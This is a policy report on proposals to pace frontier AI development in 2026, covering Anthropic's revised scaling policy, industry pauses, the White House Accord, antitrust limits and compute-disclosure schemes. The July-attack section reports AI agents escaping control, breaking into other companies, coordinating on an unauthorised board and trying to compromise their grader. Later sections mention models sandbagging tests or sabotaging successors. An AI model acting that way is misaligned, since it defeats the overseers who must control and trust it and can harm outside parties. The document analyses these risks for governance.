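On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a new version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of its rivals from those it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic no longer commits to the industry-wide measures if other developers ignore them. The two sets of measures differ most for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that every developer of such a model make a strong case that even attackers backed by the most powerful states could not steal it and use it to cause a catastrophe. Regardless of what other developers do, Anthropic promises ambitious security research, full logs of its AI development and systematic tests of its models' behaviour.

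The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish a report every three to six months explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. In some cases, outside reviewers see a nearly complete version and comment on it publicly. Anthropic had replaced a duty to stop with duties to report and, sometimes, to submit to review, whereas a staged regime starts with reporting and moves to limits on development.

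Anthropic explained that its thresholds had been hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, which left it without a strong argument that the risk was either low or high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models are available before such studies finish. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and rivals to act, but ambiguous results gave it a weak case. Federal policy had also turned towards competitiveness and growth. The highest levels would require protection that one company may be unable to provide. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called reliable defence against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

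Anthropic also argued that keeping the promise could do harm. If one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, those others would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. In the two-developer game, a player who holds back alone gets the worst payoff. Anthropic claims that the rest of the world may be worse off too.

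Critics were unconvinced. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund also describe the old policy as a commitment to pause, so hostile outsiders were not the only ones to read it that way. The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word. Some concluded that no developer's safety promise was worth anything, and asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. In April the company added a clarification that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but this gives outsiders nothing to rely on because every company has that freedom.

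The episode is only partial evidence that a promise fails when rivals are not bound. By Anthropic's own account, it gave up the promise before the situation it feared had arisen. Unclear thresholds would have caused trouble even if every rival had been bound. But the safeguards that Anthropic did adopt were manageable, and it withdrew the promise before reaching the levels at which they might not be. Anthropic can change its policy without the agreement of any rival, regulator or customer. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company.

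### Promises that depend on rivals

An appendix to the new policy contains two narrower promises to delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines roughly as those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year.

The first applies if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at this level can make such an argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

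Suppose Anthropic is five months ahead of its rivals and needs eight months to finish its safeguards. If the rivals keep going, the first promise delays Anthropic by five months at most, and probably less, because its lead would stop being significant before it disappeared. Anthropic could then continue with at least three months of safety work undone.

Neither promise applies when Anthropic is level with a rival that has weak safeguards, which is close to the case that originally worried it. Nor does either promise bind the company without good evidence about competitors, which Anthropic admits it will often lack. The second promise would mean much more if someone trustworthy could inspect every developer and report its precautions.

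### The July attack, the pauses and the letter

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 made this theoretical problem urgent. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide to the legal issues by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped and that hundreds of them took part in the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to compromise the system grading them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that they also broke into a second company, Modal Labs. IFP, a think tank, notes that Anthropic later reported similar but less complex incidents.

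Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the breach had forced the company to pause training. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, and suspended work on its next model, Astra. According to its September post *Path to Astra*, the pause lasted two weeks for training aimed at release, and the largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training again after its agents probed American government websites.

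Developers will therefore sometimes stop even though no rule forces them to and their rivals carry on. But each company that paused was repairing its own failed controls and decided for itself when to resume. A developer with a lead of months also loses little by pausing for a few weeks. These pauses are weaker evidence of whether a developer with working controls would wait half a year because the whole field was moving too fast.

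On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and later passed 1,300. Fortune (2026) named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

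The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, but said society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks (quoted in Reece, 2026). Their main concern is AI that does AI research, since each model could then speed up the creation of the next.

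IFP found that the letter gave no specific evidence for its claims and that "pacing" could mean many policies. It judged that AI is taking over more research tasks, but found conflicting evidence on whether this has sped up progress. Anthropic's own tests suggested a faster trend, while independent measurements by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August.

IFP proposed a more precise version. Analysts would identify the kinds of automated research likely to create severe risks and set thresholds for them. Once a developer crossed a threshold, policy would encourage it to move computing power and staff to serving customers or making further automation safer. This resembles Anthropic's original if-then policy, but it would apply to all developers at once, which would remove the disadvantage of stopping alone. Somebody would still have to decide whether a model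 had crossed an ambiguous threshold.

### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further than the letter and argued that developers should slow down now. He warned that within six to twelve months a group of agents as badly behaved as those in July, but more capable, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He said he had not supported a slowdown in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so researchers would have had little to study in the extra time. He now thinks that researchers could use another year or two to reduce the danger greatly. He wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders to confirm that they have, but he does not want training to stop.

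The first step is to place independent evaluators inside each frontier developer, with access like an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November.

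This step could start first because it requires no agreement between rivals, but it does require evaluators who are free to publish bad news. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Those supervisors have legal authority, however, while a company can stop inviting an evaluator it finds inconvenient. An evaluator may also depend on the company's money. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reported that Anthropic had hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. If that is right, Accenture has a great deal to lose by offending its client.

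In the second step, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would need government support. Altman endorsed pacing in general terms. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. Withholding them would do little about Amodei's main worry, because a company can use an unreleased model to build its successor. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* treated neither reply as a full endorsement of the plan.

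By December the companies had begun working on common standards through the White House Accord, but the Accord doesn't limit the pace of development. Amodei had always regarded regulation as more effective, because it also binds companies that refuse to cooperate. In November he outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and pacing more generally. He added that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily.

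The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, above all China's. It depends on a way to verify compliance and on two governments that want a slower pace. Amodei would keep American export controls on chips in the meantime. So far the United States and China have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but neither has agreed to slow down. Alberto's commentary *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reported that President Trump rejected the idea and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI and protect American dominance.

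### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, seventeen days after Amodei's essay, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and the chip maker AMD attended but did not sign.

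The one-page document commits each company to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, covering cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and keep them from breaking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

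The companies also agreed to meet to develop standards and best practices. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes a passage saying it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. The Accord therefore mentions a next stage but does not specify what would trigger it.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding". It has no legal force because Congress did not pass it, it contains no penalty, and no agency is responsible for enforcing it. It would also be hard to tell when a company had broken it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, so each company can choose an auditor and a definition of "robust" that suit it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as press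 ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

If a large developer wrote the Accord's controls into its California safety framework, SB 53 would make them enforceable, but the Accord does not call for this.

### When slowing down together is illegal

Competition law does not prevent a developer from deciding on its own to slow down. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade, so the legal risk begins when rivals agree with each other. Courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. They treat some agreements, including those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal per se, without asking whether they also did some good. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

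Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a restriction on output, since the developers would be agreeing to supply better models more slowly. If that were the agreement's only purpose, a safety justification would probably not save it. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), the society had forbidden its members to compete on price and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court held that competitors cannot defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. In 1990 it ruled against lawyers in Washington who had together refused to defend poor clients until the city raised their fees, although better pay might have improved their clients' representation.

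How easily developers can defend an agreement depends heavily on its form. Holland & Knight contrasts a promise to slow development collectively with a plan to fund safety research together while each company sets its own timetable. The second is much easier to defend. Agreements to limit training compute or the use of AI to improve AI are closer to a collective slowdown. A rule that no company releases a model with certain hacking skills until it passes a safety test probably falls in between, because it works partly like a product standard and partly like a delay.

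Sharing information through evaluators is also a risk. Suppose two developers use the same evaluator, who tells each that the other will wait until March to start its next large run. If both then wait, an injured customer could claim that they coordinated through the evaluator. Embedded evaluators would therefore need rules on what information they may pass from one company to another. Such rules are in tension with Anthropic's second conditional promise, which depends on knowing a good deal about competitors' precautions.

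A sympathetic administration could decide not to prosecute, but this would give the companies little protection. State attorneys general could still sue, as could private plaintiffs, who can claim three times their losses, and the next administration may decide to prosecute. Existing exemptions help only in part. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act has courts judge joint research under the rule of reason, and limits damages to actual losses if the participants notify the government. But the Act was written for joint development, so it is a poor fit for an agreement to delay development.

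The Defense Production Act, which Biden used for his reporting rule, offers another possible route. Its section 708 gives companies a defence against competition claims when they act under a voluntary, government-sponsored agreement for national defence. An agreement on security or testing might qualify, but using a law about production to justify slowing development would invite the same objection as using it to collect safety reports.

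In a footnote to his September essay, Amodei suggested government mediation or waivers of competition law. Holland & Knight also considers a new statutory exemption important. Trump's signature on the Accord shows official support for meetings about safety standards, but the Accord is a voluntary statement that cannot suspend an act of Congress, and it does not cover pace. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Their suspicion has some basis, because developers that could lawfully discuss their compute and release dates in the name of safety would have enough information to divide up the market.

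The government can avoid most of the difficulty by ordering the slowdown itself, because companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with one another. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, argues that the United States could do this now with little preparation. Under one of its options, developers could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier, and outside auditors would check how they used newer models. This would require a legal power that neither Biden's order nor Trump's provided.

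### Whether the industry should slow down together

Zuckerberg has questioned the need for an industry-wide slowdown. ETV Bharat reported in September that he pointed to Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns. On this view, a company that finds a problem should hold back its product, and companies without that problem need not wait. He welcomed the Accord as a significant step, and it is close to his position because it makes every company responsible for its own technology. The summer's pauses also give his view some support. His approach works best for faults that a developer can find and repair before release. It works less well against the danger that worries Amodei, in which several developers each take precautions that seem adequate but together move too fast for anyone to understand the models they are building.

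Other critics doubt the motives behind pacing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but asks why the industry should regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was ahead and preparing to go public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing down. The American Conservative calls the plan a cartel and predicts that established companies will easily afford the evaluators and paperwork while new ones struggle. Amodei gave these critics some support by writing that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

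A slowdown protects the leading developer's position if it limits the speed of progress, but not if it caps capability, because others can then catch up. Amodei's proposals mostly concern speed. Suppose the leader scores 100 on some measure of capability, its follower scores 80, and both gain 20 points a year. If a rule halves everyone's rate of progress, the gap stays at 20 points and the follower needs two years instead of one to reach the leader's present level. If the rule instead caps capability at 110, the leader stops after six months and the follower draws level a year later.

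The burden on newcomers is easier to reduce. An agreement on pacing could exempt small developers, just as SB 53 exempts them from most of its duties. But the exemption would have to end once a newcomer approached the frontier, because otherwise developers could evade the slowdown by working through small companies. The newcomer would then face the full cost of compliance just as it became a serious competitor.

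## Publishing how companies divide their compute, then setting minimums

A government that ordered a slowdown would need to know how much compute each developer uses to make AI more capable. The size of the largest training run is a poor measure of this, because developers also use chips for small experiments, producing training data and running AI agents that do research. In 2026 researchers worked out how companies could publish a breakdown of all their compute, and how a government could then set minimum shares for serving customers and for safety research. A developer that met the minimums would have much less compute left for capabilities research.

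### Recording every job

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives the most detailed design for the reporting stage. Each company would log every job its chips run and how many GPU-hours it used (a GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour). The company would label each job as R&D, inference for customers, internal inference, or monitoring, in which a model checks other activity for misuse. Each entry would record who started the job, when it ran, and on what type of chip. R&D entries would also include the code and datasets, and inference entries would include the model and the amount of text it processed.

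The company would also record links between jobs. An experiment's entry would identify any AI agent that started it, and an inference entry would note whether the company later trained on the output. An auditor could then see when an agent that looked like an office assistant was helping to design the next model. The log would normally include the text of each exchange, but some customers' contracts forbid the company to keep it. Those customers' jobs are harder to classify because nobody can read the text afterwards.

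Companies own several kinds of chip, so the next step is to convert the hours on each to H100-equivalents. If a newer chip works 2.5 times as fast as an H100, each hour on it counts as 2.5 H100-hours. The ratio is partly a matter of choice, since a chip's advantage may be larger for training than for inference. Dean and Larsen would have companies publish their ratios, which would let outsiders recalculate the total with different ratios.

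The company then separates capabilities research from everything else, using AI for some of the classification and people for the rest. The definition of capabilities research is broad and covers any compute that helps make AI more capable, even if the same work also makes AI safer. It includes training, experiments on algorithms and data, the production of training data, and any internal inference that supports these. Dean and Larsen admit that many cases are unclear, but they think the exact boundary matters little as long as a company can't get large capability gains from compute that falls outside the definition.

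Finally, the company estimates how many chips are idle, including spares, chips out of service and new chips not yet in use.

In Dean and Larsen's example, a company that is not holding back spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research and 19% on serving customers. Another 2% serves customers, but the company trains on the results, so 66% in total contributes to capabilities. Programs that check for misuse take 4%, other R&D takes 4%, and 7% is idle.

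### Publishing and checking the shares

The company would publish these shares about every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it had classified as something other than capabilities research. Projects would be selected with probability proportional to their compute, so the sample would be good at catching large misclassifications. If a tenth of the compute classified this way really went to capabilities research, 30 draws would have a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of including at least one such project. If only a fiftieth did, the chance would be about 45%, though the company would face a new sample two weeks later. Because the company would write the descriptions, readers would still have to recognise capabilities research that it had described as something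 else.

An outside auditor then checks the disclosure. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish it in a form that carries consequences for false figures. Companies would start by including it in the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires, then move as soon as possible to financial reports or a regulation with serious penalties. Dean and Larsen expect executives and directors who could be liable for mistakes to order their own internal checks.

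The figures can be wrong even if nobody lies. Employees who know that their managers want a low figure for capabilities research may classify doubtful cases as other work. Some capabilities work may also run on computers missing from the company's records. Deliberate deception is also possible, since executives could deceive the auditor or a group of employees could deceive the executives.

Dean and Larsen found their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown. A company has a much stronger reason to distort a figure once that figure determines how much research it may do. Dean and Larsen estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even with that incentive.

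Their summary of this estimate doesn't specify what the 6% is a percentage of, which makes a large difference. Suppose a company with one million H100-equivalents has to cut capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 20%, the share in Dean and Larsen's example of a company that has slowed down. That leaves 200,000 H100-equivalents for capabilities research. An error of 6% of the company's total compute would be 60,000 H100-equivalents, or 30% of the permitted amount. An error of 6% of the compute allowed for capabilities research would be only 12,000.

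It is safer to plan for the larger error, because a company that wanted to cheat would count capabilities work under other headings. Even then, the company would be using at most 260,000 H100-equivalents for capabilities research, 59% less than before. An audit of this quality could confirm that a company had slowed down a great deal, but not that it had kept exactly to its limit.

### Four ways to restrict development

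Three months before Dean and Larsen published their design, the AI Futures Project had proposed restrictions that would need figures of this kind. Its August plan has four options:

- a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that a company uses only internally;
- minimum shares of compute, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that the company publishes;
- an age limit on the models that developers use for AI research, such as nine months since the end of training;
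- a ceiling on the risk that outside assessors attribute to each company.

The group would introduce these measures roughly in this order, because the later ones could work better but take longer to prepare. It would choose either the minimum shares or the age limit, and it might skip the pause if catastrophic capabilities seemed far enough away. Unlike most staged regimes, this plan starts with its strictest measure, the pause, because that is the easiest rule to define and enforce. Later steps then let development resume under finer control.

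One way to impose a pause is to require companies to use all their compute for customers and leave whatever they can't sell idle. Any training run would then break the rule, whatever its purpose. But a company could generate large amounts of training data beforehand for use after the pause, and its engineers could keep finding ways to run existing models more cheaply. The group regards the pause as a stopgap.

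### Minimum shares for customers and safety

Under the 70% and 25% minimums, the company with one million H100-equivalents would use 700,000 for customers and 250,000 for published safety research, leaving 50,000 for capabilities research instead of 640,000. It could keep earning revenue, but it would have to find customers for more than three times as much compute as in Dean and Larsen's example. The AI Futures Project would also have companies agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from others, to keep customers' use from feeding back into research.

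Publication is meant to spare regulators from deciding what counts as safety research. A company would publish the results and code from all work done with its safety compute, apart from agreed exceptions such as code that reveals a model's architecture. It could use the compute for capabilities research, but it would pay the full cost of discoveries that its rivals got free. The group would start with a minimum of about 5%, which would do little harm even if companies misused all of it. The minimum could rise to 25% once the publication rules were working. A company could also meet the minimum by donating compute to nonprofit safety organisations.

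The two minimums add up to 95%, but the company in Dean and Larsen's example has 7% of its chips idle. If the rule counted every installed chip, the company could not meet both minimums even if it did no capabilities research. A regulator would have to either lower the minimums or count only chips in use, which would make the estimate of idle chips more important. An error of 6% of total compute would also be larger than the 5% left for capabilities research. The AI Futures Project would rely on auditors with access like an employee's. It thinks that interviewing and protecting whistleblowers might be enough to check the customer share if the penalties were harsh.

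A percentage limit also allows more research as a company buys more chips. Once a company limited to 20% had 3.2 million H100-equivalents, it could use 640,000 for capabilities research, as many as before the cut. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary*, recommends starting with a hard cap on the total compute a company may use for internal R&D. A fixed cap would not rise with the company's supply of chips.

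The AI Futures Project would instead measure capabilities regularly and adjust the shares. It suggests using something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score based on many tests, and keeping some of the tests private so that companies can't prepare for them. A company might make its model do badly on purpose, but auditors could check for hidden abilities by giving the model some training on the test tasks. OpenAI has suggested another measure. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, it published the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. Because a base model has had only pre-training, the measure would miss improvements that developers make later.

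The group used its forecasting model to estimate the effects of minimums that begin once AI has fully automated software engineering, a milestone the group calls Automated Coder. It assumed that the safety research would improve capabilities as much as spending another 5% of compute on capabilities research, for an effective total of 10%. In the model, progress slowed, but most of the extra time came while AI was still relatively weak. The group would prefer to gain time later, when AI would be more dangerous but could also do more of the safety research.

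### Older models for AI research

The age limit would allow faster progress than the minimums at low levels of capability and slower progress at high ones. It weakens the feedback loop in which each model helps to build the next. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every three months. Under a nine-month limit, its researchers always work with a model three generations old. If each generation makes them only 5% faster, the limit slows them by about 14%. If each generation doubles their speed, the limit cuts their speed to an eighth. People who doubt that AI will speed up research much should therefore expect the limit to slow progress only slightly.

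The delay also keeps a new model from working on its successor, which it might otherwise sabotage or train to share its own goals. The public could probably use each model before its developer could use it for research, which would give society more time to respond.

To enforce the limit, auditors would have to tell from a model's activity whether it was helping with AI research. Dean and Larsen suggest that their system of logs and disclosures could help with this too. Exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety research would be useful, but developers could exploit them. The AI Futures Project would drop the exceptions if they made the rule too complicated.

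### A ceiling on assessed risk

A risk ceiling would limit danger directly, whereas limits on compute or on the age of models only restrict the speed of development. Several outside assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work over a given period would lead to an irreversible catastrophe. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates and require the company to keep it below a set maximum.

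The AI Futures Project gives the example of limiting each company's risk to about 1% a month. It assumes that, at full speed, AI would take 18 months to progress from Automated Coder to outperforming top human experts at nearly all intellectual work. It puts the chance of AI permanently taking control at 75% at that speed, and at about 40% with the limit in place and the United States still ahead of China. Three companies operating for 18 months make 54 company-months. If each company-month carries an independent 1% risk, the total risk is 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42%.

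A monthly ceiling allows more total risk if the period lasts longer. If regulation stretched the 18 months to 30, a 1% monthly ceiling would permit a total risk of about 60%. To keep the total at 40%, the ceiling would have to fall below 0.6%. The group stresses that its numbers are only examples and that 1% is enormous by ordinary standards. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

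A ceiling would give companies credit for precautions that don't count under a speed limit. A company that caught a model trying to shape its successor could reduce its assessed risk by withdrawing the model. Companies would also have a reason to agree on safer but less efficient designs.

But the ceiling would depend on the assessors' judgement, and companies would pressure them. A government could also use the assessments to punish a company it disliked, and bias would be hard to prove. Compute shares are cruder but harder to abuse in this way, because the same number applies to every company. METR already assesses developers that give it access, but its report on them doesn't include the numerical risk estimates that a ceiling would require.

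### When to start

The AI Futures Project is confident that strict pacing should begin around the Automated Coder milestone. Its practical test for this is whether companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for the milestone range from 2027 to 2030. IFP cites a simple forecast by METR in which AI can do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

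The milestone is hard to use as a trigger because the companies have most of the evidence and may dispute that they have reached it. The AI Futures Project warns that AI might pass more dangerous milestones before everyone agrees that it has passed this one. Its members disagree about whether to start strict pacing immediately. Some think it would clearly do good, while others think it would help slightly or make little difference. They all support a moderate trial now, preferably a minimum of 5% to 20% of compute for safety research, so that companies and officials can learn how to run such a scheme.

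### Collecting evidence before restricting

Two other organisations would gather more evidence before slowing developers down. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would require developers to report confidentially how far they have automated AI research. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026) limits this requirement to developers that have begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

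These developers would report every quarter how much compute AI systems use for autonomous work in each of four categories, and how much of the output people check. They would also report whether people can intervene before the AI's work goes into use, and whether there is too much of it to examine properly. If automation changed significantly between reports, the developer would have four business days to tell the government. ARI adapted this system from the quarterly accounts and prompt notices that American law requires of publicly traded companies.

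ARI's reports would show how much research AI does by itself, while Dean and Larsen's disclosures would show what the research is for. A company might spend 64% of its compute on capabilities research with people directing nearly all of that research, or 20% with AI directing nearly all of it. ARI's figures would be more useful for judging whether a company was close to Automated Coder, and Dean and Larsen's would be more useful for checking whether it had then slowed down.

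Most of ARI's information would remain secret. The public would see summaries about safety and oversight and an annual report that combined the companies' figures. Secrecy protects commercial information, and ARI also promises that no company will be penalized just for disclosing something truthfully. But companies could not use confidential reports to confirm that a particular competitor was holding back.

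ARI proposes no minimum shares of compute. A worrying report could lead to an inspection, stricter reporting or tougher safety standards in the next review. In an emergency, senior officials could order a developer to stop training or using a model. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The system would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on the proposal in October, when Clayton's task force was working out the government's relationship with developers.

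IFP would reallocate compute only after automated research crossed a threshold for severe risk, and it would use incentives instead of fixed minimums. Until then, it recommends 23 preparatory measures. These include having companies publish information about automation, giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year, and building a data centre where outsiders can fully verify how the operators use it. IFP chose measures that would be worth having even if automated research proved harmless and would not slow the spread of existing AI. It also wanted to avoid putting cautious companies at a disadvantage or creating a regulator that would be easy to misuse.

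In IFP's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they are not certain that the benefits of pacing AI development outweigh the downsides, especially if the government implements it badly. Even the paced development they have in mind could be much faster than today's. If the danger turns out to be small, IFP's approach will have done little harm. If it is large, the government will have to set thresholds and create incentives while AI is already improving quickly. IFP's main worry about not preparing is that a frightened public would demand something cruder, such as a ban on new data centres.

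### The missing legal authority

No American statute lets officials tell a company how to divide its compute. The AI Futures Project thinks pacing could start immediately, but it concedes that some of its proposals may need approval from Congress, as might an agency with the power to compel audits.

The bills under discussion would give the government a different power, for use in emergencies. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* reported in July that the FRONTIER Act would let the government suspend development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In October Anthropic circulated a narrower draft. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, officials could block a model only with a judge's approval, and only if there was imminent danger of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic,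 such as more than 50 deaths. Either law might allow a short emergency pause. A permanent 70% minimum would need separate authority because it would also bind companies that posed no imminent danger.

Reporting could begin sooner. Companies can publish their own figures at any time, and the experts advising California's governor have already proposed requiring developers to disclose the compute they use to automate AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks states or the companies themselves could also enforce some of the restrictions. But Anthropic's draft would override certain state laws, and an agreement between rivals to limit research compute would carry the antitrust risks that Holland & Knight identified.

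### Research that serves both purposes

Much AI research improves both safety and capabilities. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably prevents accidents and also makes the model more useful. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of the two, and it doubts that a regulator could separate them, since companies know far more about their own work than a regulator would.

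Under Dean and Larsen's definition, mixed research counts as capabilities research. This makes capabilities research harder to hide, but a company under a tight limit would have less reason to do mixed research, however much it helped safety. Under the AI Futures Project's minimums, mixed research can count towards the safety share if the company publishes it. A regulator therefore could not simply compare figures published under Dean and Larsen's definition with the 25% minimum.

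A drawback of publication is that a company may keep its best code and methods out of its safety experiments to avoid revealing them. Researchers may then learn less from the results about the company's most advanced models. The AI Futures Project suggests letting safety researchers ask auditors for permission to withhold more. Alternatively, the research could stay private, and auditors could estimate how much it would improve the company's models. A regulator could then adjust the minimum, but the regulator would again be relying on the kind of judgement that publication was supposed to make unnecessary.

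### Whether China would catch up

President Trump has rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. The AI Futures Project replies that the United States could slow down for a while and speed up again if China came close to overtaking it. It puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because Chinese companies learn a great deal from American models and methods and would have nothing new to copy.

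If the American lead is six months and China would need twelve months to close it, China's speed without American help is about half the frontier's current speed. American developers could then slow to roughly half speed without losing their lead. In practice they would probably lose some of it, because Chinese companies would keep learning from what the Americans released.

The group adds that American companies' security is too weak to keep out state hackers. If the United States races ahead, China may steal the result, so a slower pace with better security could even increase the American lead. China might also slow down for its own safety, and experience at home would help if the two countries later negotiated an agreement.

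ChinaTalk's December analysis, *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, reached similar estimates. It puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind and says they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans. It relies partly on IFP's calculation that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese rivals, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimated that Chinese companies recover about half of that lead through distillation.

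ChinaTalk concluded that limits on compute would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. Each further step in capability takes several times more compute, so a large cut in compute reduces the lead by a comparatively small amount. If a 16-fold compute advantage gives a 13-month lead and every doubling contributes equally, each doubling adds 3.25 months. Cutting capabilities research from 64% to 20% of compute would then shorten the lead by about 5.5 months, to 7.5 months. Cutting it to 10%, as in the AI Futures Project's model, would shorten the lead by 8.7 months, to about four. These estimates leave out distillation, which would shrink the lead further. ChinaTalk's conclusion is therefore more secure for a moderate limit than for a strict one.

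China's shortage of chips gives the United States some extra time. Transformer reported that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model, but Huawei could supply only 16,000. He expected the shortage to last at least three years. But according to an American official, the developer of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that alarmed Washington in July, had used smuggled Nvidia chips or rented them in Thailand. If Chinese companies can get round export controls this way, they may catch up sooner than the estimates suggest.

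Some of the proposed restrictions could also help Chinese companies. A 70% minimum for customers would make American models cheaper or more widely available, including to people who collect their answers for distillation. Under the nine-month limit, a Chinese company could learn from a newly released American model while the model's own developer still could not use it for research. Developers have begun to hide their models' full reasoning and block suspicious users. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk also considered having companies wait longer before releasing models. That would leave less to copy, but the companies could keep using the unreleased models to develop better ones.

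The AI Futures Project believes that the United States could gain about a year at most by slowing down alone, and that an international agreement could gain several years or even decades. It therefore wants domestic limits to become part of such an agreement as early as possible. Rival governments would need stronger checks than those proposed for American companies. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a June working paper on verification between states, predicts that overall figures, such as the share of compute used for training, would not be enough to expose a secret programme.

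## A draft treaty that caps training, and the checks it depends on

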